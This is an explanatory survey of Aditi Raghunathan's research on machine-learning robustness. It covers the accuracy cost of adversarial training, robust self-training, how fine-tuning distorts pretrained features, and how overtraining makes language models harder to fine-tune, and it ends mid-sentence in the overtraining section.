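# Aditi Raghunathan's research on robustness and distribution shift

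## Background, and why adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy

Aditi Raghunathan is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies why machine-learning models that do well in testing fail when conditions change, and how to train models that fail less. She earned a bachelor's degree at IIT Madras in 2016 and a doctorate under Percy Liang at Stanford in 2021, and her thesis won a Stanford prize, according to *Aditi Raghunathan*, a biography on the site of ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. She was then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. She became a professor at Carnegie Mellon in fall 2022, according to her Stanford University page, and leads the AI Reliability Lab there, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows* (2026).

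In a *Community Perspective* interview with Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports her work, Raghunathan uses robustness to mean good performance on test examples that come from a different distribution than the training data. A distribution describes which inputs occur, how often, and with which correct answers. Standard machine learning assumes that the distribution stays the same after training, but in practice it often changes. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. For example, if a diagnostic model is trained on patients from one hospital, new patients from that hospital provide in-distribution (ID) test data. Patients from a second hospital, with slightly different equipment or a different demographic mix, provide out-of-distribution (OOD) test data. Raghunathan cites the second hospital as a case where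 models fail.

When a model is moved to a second hospital, the data shifts naturally, and nobody has chosen the new data to make the model fail. An attacker, by contrast, chooses alterations because they work, such as small stickers on a stop sign that can make a self-driving car classify it as a speed limit sign. A model handles natural shift well if its average error on the new source of data is low. Robustness to worst-case alterations is a stricter standard, because the model fails on an input if even one permitted alteration of it produces a wrong answer.

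Pretraining is the first, long stage of training, on broad data. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a narrower task, and it updates all the model's parameters unless stated otherwise. Developers fine-tune models to correct and specialise them, but this can also make a model lose abilities it had before. A network's features are the internal representation it computes from an input, and its head is the last layer, which turns the features into an answer. These terms are not needed for Raghunathan's 2020 study of adversarial training, which examines how extra training data with correct labels can make a model worse when it learns a single task from the start.

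### The puzzle and the earlier explanations

A change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier mislabel a photograph. The usual defence is adversarial training, which searches at each step for a small alteration of an image that fools the current model, then trains the model on the altered image with its original label. Researchers measure both ordinary error, which is the error on unaltered test inputs, and robust error, which is the error when an adversary may replace each test input x with the worst member of a set T(x) of small, label-preserving alterations. In image experiments, T(x) typically contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most 8/255 of their range.

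Adversarial training lowers robust error but usually raises ordinary error. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, report a typical case on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A network with standard training classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the same architecture after adversarial training. This drop is surprising because the altered images that adversarial training adds are correctly labeled, so one would expect them to rule out only wrong models.

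Accuracy and robustness may conflict in the data themselves. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which they provably do. One input feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many others are each only weakly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it almost perfectly. An adversary who can shift every feature slightly can reverse the weak correlations but not the strong one. Accuracy above 95% therefore depends on features that the adversary controls, and any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, regardless of how much training data it had. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into ordinary error plus "boundary error", the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly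 but that a small change can push across its decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, uses this split to trade one kind of error against the other.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, attributed the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness to model classes that are too simple. In one of his examples, each feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With enough features, a linear classifier that adds them up is almost always right, but an adversary who can move each feature by one half can flip the sign of the sum. Rounding every feature back to +1 or −1 before adding would completely undo the attack, but a linear classifier cannot round, so the accurate and robust solution lies outside the class.

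Both accounts imply that the trade-off would remain even with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues doubted that either account applies to photographs. If people cannot see the alterations, they can classify the altered images as accurately as the originals, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images, so limited expressive power is unlikely to be the cause. On CIFAR-10, the gap in ordinary error between adversarial and standard training shrank as the labelled training set grew.

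The appeal to human vision has since weakened. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered within the usual 8/255 limit. They estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fit their original labels. The study was small, but it suggests that the benchmark's "label-preserving" alterations do not always preserve the label.

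Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) provided firmer support in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, where they measured how far apart the classes lie. On CIFAR-10, every test image differs from the nearest training image of another class by at least 0.220 in some pixel, while an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.031. They proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for data separated this way, and they attributed the observed trade-off to training methods that generalize poorly. Their measurement is compatible with the human study because it covers only the images in the dataset. An altered picture of a horse can stop looking like a horse to people without coming close to any deer picture in the dataset.

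The evidence on dataset size is mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it as the number grew. This is nearly the opposite of the 2020 trend. Concurrent theoretical work by Min, Chen and Karbasi may reconcile the two results. In their analysis, the gap for weak adversaries first widens with more data and then closes, so the two teams may have observed different parts of the same curve, though neither experiment settles the question.

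### How a correct example can do harm

The same Stanford-led team had already shown that the earlier accounts were incomplete. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) built a learning problem in which the best predictor is both accurate and robust, yet adversarial training still lowers ordinary accuracy. The 2020 paper identifies when this happens. Its explanation relies on models being overparameterized, meaning they have enough free parameters to fit their training data in many different ways. A built-in tendency of the training procedure, called inductive bias, determines which of these solutions it reaches.

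The paper analyses linear regression without noise, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs and some set of true weights gives every label exactly. Among all weights that fit the training data, the procedure chooses those with the smallest norm, or sum of squares. A three-dimensional example is enough to show the problem.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, c) and the training set is the single point (0, 0, 1), whose correct label is c. Fitting this point fixes the third weight at c and leaves the first two free, so the smallest solution is (0, 0, c). Only the first weight is wrong, by 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero, ordinary error is the sum of the squared mistakes in the weights, each multiplied by the variance of the matching input. If the first two inputs have variances 1 and 10, the error is 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1.

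Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1, requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest pair that does so is (0.5, 0.5). The first weight moves halfway to its true value. The second, which was correct at zero, is now off by 0.5, in the direction where the input variance is ten times as large. The error therefore rises from 1 to 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75, even though the new point is correctly labeled. If both variances had been 1, the error would have fallen to 0.5. With these true weights, the extra point increases the error exactly when the second variance is more than three times the first.

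Theorem 1 of the paper gives the general rule. Call w the part of the true weights that remains unlearned even after the extra data, and v the part that the extra data newly supply. Before the addition the model is missing v + w; afterwards it is missing only w. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the reduction in ordinary error is

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term is the benefit of learning v, and it is never negative. The second is a cross term, which can be negative. In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w = (0.5, −0.5, 0). Before the extra point, the two gaps cancelled in the second direction, so the second weight was right. Learning v removed one of those gaps and left the other as an error. The benefit is 2.75 and the cross term is −4.5, so the "reduction" in error is −1.75, meaning the error rises from 1 to 2.75.

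The formula also shows when extra data are safe. If all inputs vary equally and independently, the cross term vanishes because v and w are perpendicular. If the original and extra points together span every direction, w is zero, which fits the expectation that the trade-off fades with enough data. Error can increase by a large amount only if the true weights are considerably more complex, as measured by their norm, than the solution standard training finds.

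A second example from the paper is more like adversarial training as practised. The true function is a staircase, and nearly all the data sit at the front edge of each step. Standard training here selects the smoothest curve through the points, which is a straight line up the stairs and is nearly right everywhere. Augmented training must also fit points slightly further along each step, at the same height. It learns the flat part of each step correctly, but its curve stays flat beyond the last step in the training data, where the true function still rises. Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a family of such problems in which, as steps are added, the error of standard training tends to zero while the error of augmented training grows without limit.

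The proof covers linear models with a known inductive bias. The counterpart of "smallest weights" in a deep network is much less clear, so the explanation for deep networks relies on analogy and the experiments.

### Robust self-training

If the loss of accuracy comes from a bias that ignores how inputs are distributed, a remedy should use information about that distribution. Unlabelled inputs, which are easy to collect, can provide it. Raghunathan and colleagues found that an existing method, robust self-training, uses unlabelled inputs in this way. Several groups, including one with Raghunathan, had proposed it in 2019 to improve robustness. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), by Uesato and colleagues, reported that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the gain in robust accuracy that the same number of labelled images would have given. The 2020 paper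 also examined the method's effect on ordinary accuracy.

The procedure starts with standard training on the labelled data, which produces an accurate but fragile model. This model then labels a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and some of these pseudo-labels are wrong. A second model trains on both sets together. Its loss penalises disagreement with the labels and pseudo-labels on unaltered inputs, as well as any change in prediction under the worst permitted alteration. The pseudo-labels keep the second model's predictions close to the first's on the kinds of input that actually occur, and the penalty for changed predictions makes the second model robust.

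By Theorem 2, robust self-training in the linear setting never has higher ordinary error than the standard model, and its robust error equals its ordinary error, which is the lowest it could be. The method moves the standard model's weights to the nearest weights that fit the labelled data and give the same prediction under any permitted alteration, where distance is measured by Σ, the effect on ordinary error. The true weights satisfy the same constraints, and moving to the nearest point of such a set cannot increase the distance to any point in it. In the three-dimensional example, if c = 1, so that the two points share a label, and the difference between them is the only direction of alteration, robust self-training gives first and second weights of 10/11 and 1/11, and the error drops from 1 to about 0.09.

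The guarantee needs noiseless labels, a truly linear relation, alterations that never change the right answer, and unlimited unlabelled data, so that Σ is known exactly. CIFAR-10 fully meets none of these conditions. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, the team used 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and attacked every model within the 8/255 limit.

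| Training method | Unlabelled images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

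Robust self-training scored 4.5 points higher than plain adversarial training on ordinary accuracy and 12.7 points higher on robust accuracy. This narrowed the shortfall in ordinary accuracy against standard training from 7.9 points to 3.4. That comparison slightly favours robust self-training, because the standard model saw no unlabelled images. Against standard self-training, which used the same 500,000 unlabelled images, the shortfall is 4.6 points. Robust self-training therefore only reduced the trade-off in the network, although it removes it entirely in the theorem. With smaller alterations, it beat standard training on unaltered images at every size of labelled training set. It also raised ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 95.8% for rotations and shifts of the image, where robust training does not lower ordinary accuracy. The paper left open whether enough unlabelled data could remove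 the trade-off altogether.

### The trade-off since 2020

The gap in ordinary accuracy remains. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, under the 8/255 limit, the robust models trailed ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture by 7.59 points on average. This average pools models from 2018 to 2024, which obscures their improvement over time. The mean ordinary accuracy of robust models rose from 84.6% for those published in 2020 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. The most robust model has 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, the latter measured with a stronger set of attacks than the 2020 paper used. Its ordinary accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average gap is 17.47 points, though Bunzel had to compare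 most of those models with a related architecture rather than the same one.

More data has helped, with diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on up to 300 million synthetic images and extrapolated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% even with unlimited data and computing power. Their forecast is about robust accuracy, so it bears only indirectly on the open question of 2020, but it gives little reason to expect that more data alone will resolve it. Robust self-training is still considered a remedy; a survey passage in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits it with improving the achievable trade-off.

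Researchers have not agreed on one cause either. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that the model only barely classifies correctly. Weakening the alterations applied to those images improved ordinary accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged. They attribute this to a mismatch between changes in the input and changes in the network's internal representation. Their training method, designed to reduce that mismatch, improves the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness but does not eliminate it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside special cases, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy even with infinite data. This is consistent with the 2020 theorems, which assume that some predictor has neither ordinary nor robust error. No such predictor exists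 when classes follow overlapping bell curves, as in a Gaussian mixture. Researchers still dispute which description better suits photographs, and both may partly apply.

The problem also occurs in pretrained models. Adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP, a widely used model that connects images and text, more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes a lighter form of adaptation to limit this loss and calls combining robustness with accuracy a critical open problem.

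## How fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

Fine-tuning on unaltered data can also make a pretrained model less robust. The usual alternative is linear probing, which trains only a new head and keeps the pretrained features frozen. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy on in-distribution test data, and researchers had mostly used it for out-of-distribution data too. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that linear probing often does better on out-of-distribution data when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

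### The mechanism

A pretrained network has no head for the new task, so the developer adds one with random or zero weights. The network's first answers are mostly wrong, and fine-tuning corrects them by changing the head and the features together. The features change mainly for inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data, and in a linear network they change only along input directions that occur in that data. The head ends up matched to the changed features, so it gives wrong answers on out-of-distribution inputs, whose features have changed less. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion."

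The effect appears even in a network with two inputs that computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a head, v. The true function is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has produced feature weights of (0.707, 0.707), so a head of 1.414 would reproduce the true function. The only fine-tuning example is the input (1, 0), with label 1.

Linear probing keeps the feature weights fixed and solves 0.707v = 1, which gives v = 1.414. On the unseen input (0, 1), it predicts 1.414 × 0.707 = 1, which is correct.

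Fine-tuning from a zero head minimises (vb₁ − 1)². The weight b₂ does not appear in this expression, so it stays at 0.707. With very small training steps, the other two numbers change at the rates

dv/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)b₁ and db₁/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)v.

Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by b₁ gives the same result, so v² − b₁² stays constant throughout training. It starts at 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, and the two conditions give v = 0.884 and b₁ = 1.132. The network fits its training example perfectly, but on (0, 1) it predicts 0.884 × 0.707 = 0.62.

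Stopping earlier would not help, because the prediction on (0, 1) climbs steadily from 0 to 0.62, and the correct value is 1. The final prediction depends on where the head starts. It is 0.80 when the head starts at 1 and 1.37 when it starts at 2, and it is correct only when the head starts at 1.414.

### What the theory proves

Theorem 3.3 of the paper extends this argument to linear networks with many inputs and features. It gives a lower bound on the OOD error of fine-tuning throughout training. The bound is higher when the initial head is further from the ideal one and lower when the pretrained features are worse. Worse features lower the bound because the errors from pretraining and fine-tuning could in principle cancel, although Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely.

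In the proof, fine-tuning never changes features in unseen directions, so low error there requires a head close to the ideal one. A badly initialised head must move far to get that close. Because of the conserved quantity, the features along the training directions must then change a lot too, which causes errors on inputs in those directions instead.

The theorem assumes a two-layer linear network, squared loss and infinitesimal training steps. The training inputs must leave many directions unseen, while the OOD data must vary in every direction. The pretrained features must be close to a set that works for both ID and OOD data, and no combination of them may depend on the training directions alone.

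Further results show that as the pretrained features approach perfection, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does better on ID data because it can correct imperfect features, while a new head alone generally cannot fit the data exactly if the features are imperfect. As in the 2020 study, the outcome depends on which of many possible solutions training reaches, but here the starting point and path of training determine the solution.

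### The ten-dataset experiment

Kumar and colleagues trained networks on six image datasets and tested them on ten OOD datasets. The networks had been pretrained with CLIP or with versions of MoCo, which uses unlabelled images. The team chose learning rates and stopping points using only ID data. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on ID data and linear probing averaged 82.9%, but linear probing was 6.9 points more accurate on OOD data.

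| Training data | OOD test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | +24.2 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 52.4% | 70.6% | +18.2 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-A (images that fooled an earlier network) | 27.8% | 45.7% | +17.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% | +5.9 |
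| FMoW satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | +4.6 |
| Living-17 animals | Other kinds of the same animals | 77.8% | 82.2% | +4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, a similar dataset from another source | 82.4% | 85.1% | +2.7 |
| Entity-30 objects and animals | Other kinds within the same categories | 60.7% | 63.2% | +2.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNetV2, a close replica | 71.5% | 69.7% | −1.8 |
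| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3% | 82.7% | −9.6 |
| **Average** | | **59.3%** | **66.2%** | **+6.9** |

Linear probing leads by 24 points on DomainNet's OOD data, and without DomainNet its average advantage falls to 5.0 points. DomainNet is also unusual because linear probing did better on its ID data too, with 89.4% accuracy against 84.5%. The training set had only about 20,000 images, so part of the gap may come from scarce data.

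Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the two replicas, as the theory would suggest, since their images differ very little from the training data. It also did better when the pretrained features were weaker. When the team replaced the MoCo-v2 network on Living-17 with a MoCo-v1 network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning reached 71% on OOD data and linear probing 66%.

To test the mechanism, the team measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's features. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The ID features moved further, as predicted, but the difference is much smaller than in the linear theory, where features in unseen directions do not move at all. On the satellite images, the OOD features moved further, contrary to the prediction.

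For a stronger test, the team used early stopping to check whether fine-tuning did worse only because it had trained for too long. They chose the stopping points and other settings using the OOD test data itself, which a developer would not normally have. Fine-tuning's average rose to 61.3%, still well below the 67.1% for linear probing. The satellite dataset was again an exception, with fine-tuning ahead by about three points.

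### Linear probing before fine-tuning

If a bad initial head causes the distortion, training the head first should reduce it. LP-FT trains the head by linear probing, then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that head. Practitioners already used the method occasionally, but Kumar and colleagues were the first to apply it to OOD accuracy. Unlike robust self-training, it needs no unlabelled data.

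LP-FT averaged 85.7% on ID data and 68.9% on OOD data, beating the other two methods on both. It also changed the features far less than plain fine-tuning did, by a factor of about 17 for ID images on Living-17. ID and OOD accuracy usually rise together, so the team also compared networks with equal ID accuracy. When both networks had 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and plain fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

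The proof for LP-FT covers only perfect pretrained features. With such features, linear probing finds the ideal head and the training error is zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In the two-input example, the head would stay at 1.414. Since linear probing alone is already perfect under this assumption, the proof does not show that fine-tuning afterward is useful. When the features are imperfect and fine-tuning has something to improve, the evidence for LP-FT is experimental.

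### Averaging weights and reusing the pretraining task

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing each image with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". These captions also provide an initial head for fine-tuning, which Kumar and colleagues suggested using. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started from this head in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, but it did not prevent the damage. Fine-tuning a large CLIP model raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted datasets from 73.4% to 68.6%.

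Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages each parameter of the original model with the same parameter of the fine-tuned one. Equal weighting gave 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted datasets, better than either model alone. Averaging two separately trained networks normally produces a useless one, but it works here because fine-tuning starts from the original model, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of parameters. The original model must already be able to attempt the task, but it doesn't have to be good at it. WiSE-FT improved OOD results even on wildlife and satellite images, where CLIP's accuracy started below 30%.

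WiSE-FT also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Wortsman and colleagues found that two learning rates could produce models that differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data. A developer with only ID test data would not see the larger difference.

Raghunathan's group at Carnegie Mellon later tried fine-tuning without the new head. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned each class label into a caption and continued CLIP's original training, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. They compared this method, FLYP, with the alternatives on a smaller CLIP model. The last two columns of the table give results after averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with the original model's, as in WiSE-FT.

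| Method | ImageNet | Five shifted datasets | ImageNet, averaged | Shifted datasets, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.7% | – | – |
| Linear probing | 79.9% | 57.2% | 80.0% | 58.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% | 82.5% | 61.3% |
| LP-FT | 81.8% | 60.5% | 82.1% | 61.8% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.2% | 82.9% | 63.2% |

FLYP roughly matches LP-FT on the shifted datasets without averaging and outperforms it only with averaging. On wildlife photographs and satellite images, linear probing did worse than fine-tuning even on OOD data. On satellite images, linear probing scored 30.5% and fine-tuning 39.2%, the reverse of their 2022 ranking. The 2022 study used a network pretrained on satellite images, whereas CLIP handles them poorly, so the reversal fits the condition that pretrained features must be good. The two studies also split and scored the data differently.

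Goyal and colleagues could not fully explain why FLYP works. Replacing its training objective with the usual classification objective made results worse, even with the same captions and trainable parts, and freezing the text half of the model also made them worse. Correcting an apparent flaw, in which the objective pushes an image away from another caption of its own class, lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a medical dataset.

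*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, reports that fine-tuning CLIP on 100,000 ImageNet photographs slightly reduced its accuracy on other tasks, while fine-tuning it on the same number of noisy image-caption pairs from the web slightly improved that accuracy.

### Tests on newer models

Ordinary fine-tuning still causes this damage. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports severe losses on OOD data and on tasks outside the fine-tuning set. The evidence for LP-FT as a remedy has become more mixed. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that it was generally ineffective for large vision models when training data was scarce. In that setting, updating the whole model often lowered accuracy despite the better head.

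Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, identify a case where LP-FT should fail. They study a small nonlinear network that needs one feature it did not learn in pretraining. Linear probing compensates for the missing feature by giving the existing ones the wrong weights. Fine-tuning must then readjust the head, which distorts the features. In simulations, LP-FT distorted the features about as much as plain fine-tuning did. Training the head far faster than the rest of the network preserved them much better, as did penalising movement away from the pretrained weights.

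Kumar and colleagues had tried versions of both alternatives on Living-17. Those versions reached about 80% on OOD data, compared with 82.6% for LP-FT. The results are compatible if the pretrained network already had most of the features that Living-17 requires. LP-FT would then work better on tasks that reuse existing features than on tasks that need new ones.

Language models can face the same problem when developers turn them into reward models, which score answers and help train other models. Developers usually attach a randomly initialized scoring head to a pretrained language model. According to *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), this head can distort the features and weaken out-of-distribution performance. The paper proposes keeping the original text-generating head and continuing to train it alongside the new one.

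In robotics, developers attach a whole new network, a randomly initialised "action expert" that produces movements, to a pretrained model that handles images and text. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that naively training the two together causes a significant loss of pretrained knowledge. Its method stops the expert's gradients from updating the pretrained model and instead trains that model to predict actions as discrete tokens.

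Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, tested these two measures separately. On recorded driving scenes, blocking gradients made little difference when the pretrained model also learned to predict action tokens. Without that task, letting the gradients through reduced the error in predicted paths by about a quarter on both ID and OOD scenes. The pattern held even when the team trained the expert alone first, much as LP-FT first trains the head. In simulated driving, with both parts trained together from the start, letting the gradients through increased progress along the route by about 17% with the token task and 40% without it. These results weaken the case for blocking gradients by default, but they do not rule out feature distortion, because all the models also continued to train on general image-and-text tasks, which may have protected their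 features.

### Lost abilities and unused ones

When a model's accuracy falls after fine-tuning, it may have lost an ability or merely stopped applying it. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) found that a different prompt can restore abilities that language models seem to have lost, according to a summary in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). In such cases, fine-tuning has changed when the model uses an ability, but the ability remains. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from controlled experiments with synthetic data, in which the model kept its knowledge but no longer applied it to the old task.

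Palit and colleagues found that both kinds of loss can occur in the same training run. They trained a network on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it only on new ones. When the new answers overlapped with just one of two sets of old facts, recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and later declined slowly. Early in fine-tuning, the network's representations of the old facts shifted in the same direction, which hid the facts but left the differences between them largely intact. The shift reversed once the network had learned the new facts. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulated and caused a lasting loss.

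Weight averaging can also recover some of the variety in language models' answers that fine-tuning suppresses. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied WiSE-FT to models trained on mathematical reasoning. The averaged model combined the more varied answers of early fine-tuning with the higher first-try accuracy of later fine-tuning.

The damage in the two-input example is harder to undo. Fine-tuning leaves the weight for the unseen input at its pretrained value of 0.707 but increases the other weight to 1.132. No single head can now give the right answer for both inputs, so the features would have to change again.

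## Why longer pretraining can make language models harder to fine-tune

Kumar and colleagues compared ways of fine-tuning a given pretrained model. Raghunathan's group later asked whether the length of pretraining affects the damage from fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining beyond some amount of data can improve the base model (the model before any fine-tuning) but make the fine-tuned model worse. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

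### Why developers train small models for so long

Developers measure pretraining data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a fixed amount of computing power, they can train a larger model on less data or a smaller one on more. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best base model.

That estimate counts only the computing power used for training. Running a model also takes computing power, and a small model needs less of it, so developers often train small models on far more data than the ratio suggests. Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 13 times the recommended amount, and Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 94 times that amount. Earlier work that Springer and colleagues cite found that pretraining loss keeps falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, so the extra data looks harmless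 if one examines only the base model.

### The OLMo experiments

The team used public models whose developers had released checkpoints, which are copies saved during pretraining. The main model was OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters and comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The team fine-tuned six of its checkpoints, saved after 0.04 to 3 trillion tokens. Some runs trained models to follow requests (instruction tuning), using the Anthropic-HH and TULU datasets. Others trained them to answer questions about images, using a procedure called LLaVA. For each checkpoint, the team chose the learning rate (which sets the size of each training update) that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task.

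Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving as pretraining continued. After instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, its performance matched that of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

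AlpacaEval normally compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, but a model this small would almost always lose. The team instead measured how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to those of another fine-tuned OLMo-1B, so the scores are not comparable with published ones.

After LLaVA training, scores on image questions kept rising with longer pretraining, but accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell. On ARC and two other language benchmarks, later checkpoints lost more of their base accuracy during fine-tuning, but the team reported no outright decline in final accuracy with longer pretraining.

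OLMo-2-7B, a larger model, showed no catastrophic overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens. This may mean that larger models are less prone to it, or only that 3 trillion tokens is too few for the effect to appear. At that point OLMo-2-7B had been trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the threshold depends on this ratio, which the study did not establish, a model with 7 billion parameters would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens.

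### Separating training length from learning rate

The public checkpoints have another limitation. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining (annealing). All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run, so the later ones had seen more data and also had a lower learning rate. Graphcore Research's *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, a short review that shares the paper's title, notes that the lower learning rate could create the appearance of catastrophic overtraining.

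Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each run had its own schedule, which lowered the learning rate to zero by the end. The team then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They measured it on web text to gauge how much a model had kept from pretraining, and on the fine-tuning task to gauge how well it had learned the new material.

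The team first added random noise to the weights. Noise of a fixed size raised perplexity more the longer the model had been pretrained, which they call progressive sensitivity. Perplexity after noise is the base model's perplexity plus this increase. Early in pretraining, the base model's perplexity falls faster than the increase grows, so the total falls. Later the increase grows faster and the total rises, which produces a U-shaped curve. With larger noise, the bottom of the U comes after fewer pretraining tokens.

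Fine-tuning changes weights in a more structured way, but it produced the same pattern. At a fixed learning rate, it moved the weights about the same distance regardless of how long pretraining had lasted, but it raised web-text perplexity more in models that had been pretrained longer. At high learning rates, perplexity on the new task sometimes followed a U-shaped curve too.

In practice, developers tune the learning rate for each model, and a lower rate can offset greater sensitivity. The outcome depends on how the best rate for the new task changes as pretraining lengthens:

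- If it stays constant, performance eventually declines on both the new task and the pretraining data.
- If it falls slowly, the new task can keep improving while performance on the pretraining data declines.
- If it falls quickly, both can keep improving.

Results for the model with 30 million parameters varied by task, even with tuned learning rates. Web-text perplexity eventually rose after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets in the main comparison: mathematics problems, Python code, film reviews and RTE, which asks whether one sentence implies another. Perplexity on the new task rose for RTE and TREC, a question-classification dataset. Neither measure got worse for SIQA, a dataset about social situations. A learning rate below the best one can delay the loss of pretrained abilities, but the model then learns the new task less well.

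### A linear model of overtraining

The paper's theory explains how better learning can make a network more fragile. It models a two-layer linear network that must learn several features, each with a strength s. Starting from very small weights, the network learns the features in order from strongest to weakest. Its loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the features it has not yet learned, so learning a feature lowers the loss by s².

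Each learned feature also makes the network more sensitive to noise. The network represents the feature with a weight of √s in each layer, and each of these weights amplifies noise in the other layer. If there are d features and the noise on every weight has variance γ², learning the feature adds 2dγ²s to the expected loss. The total change in loss after noise is therefore

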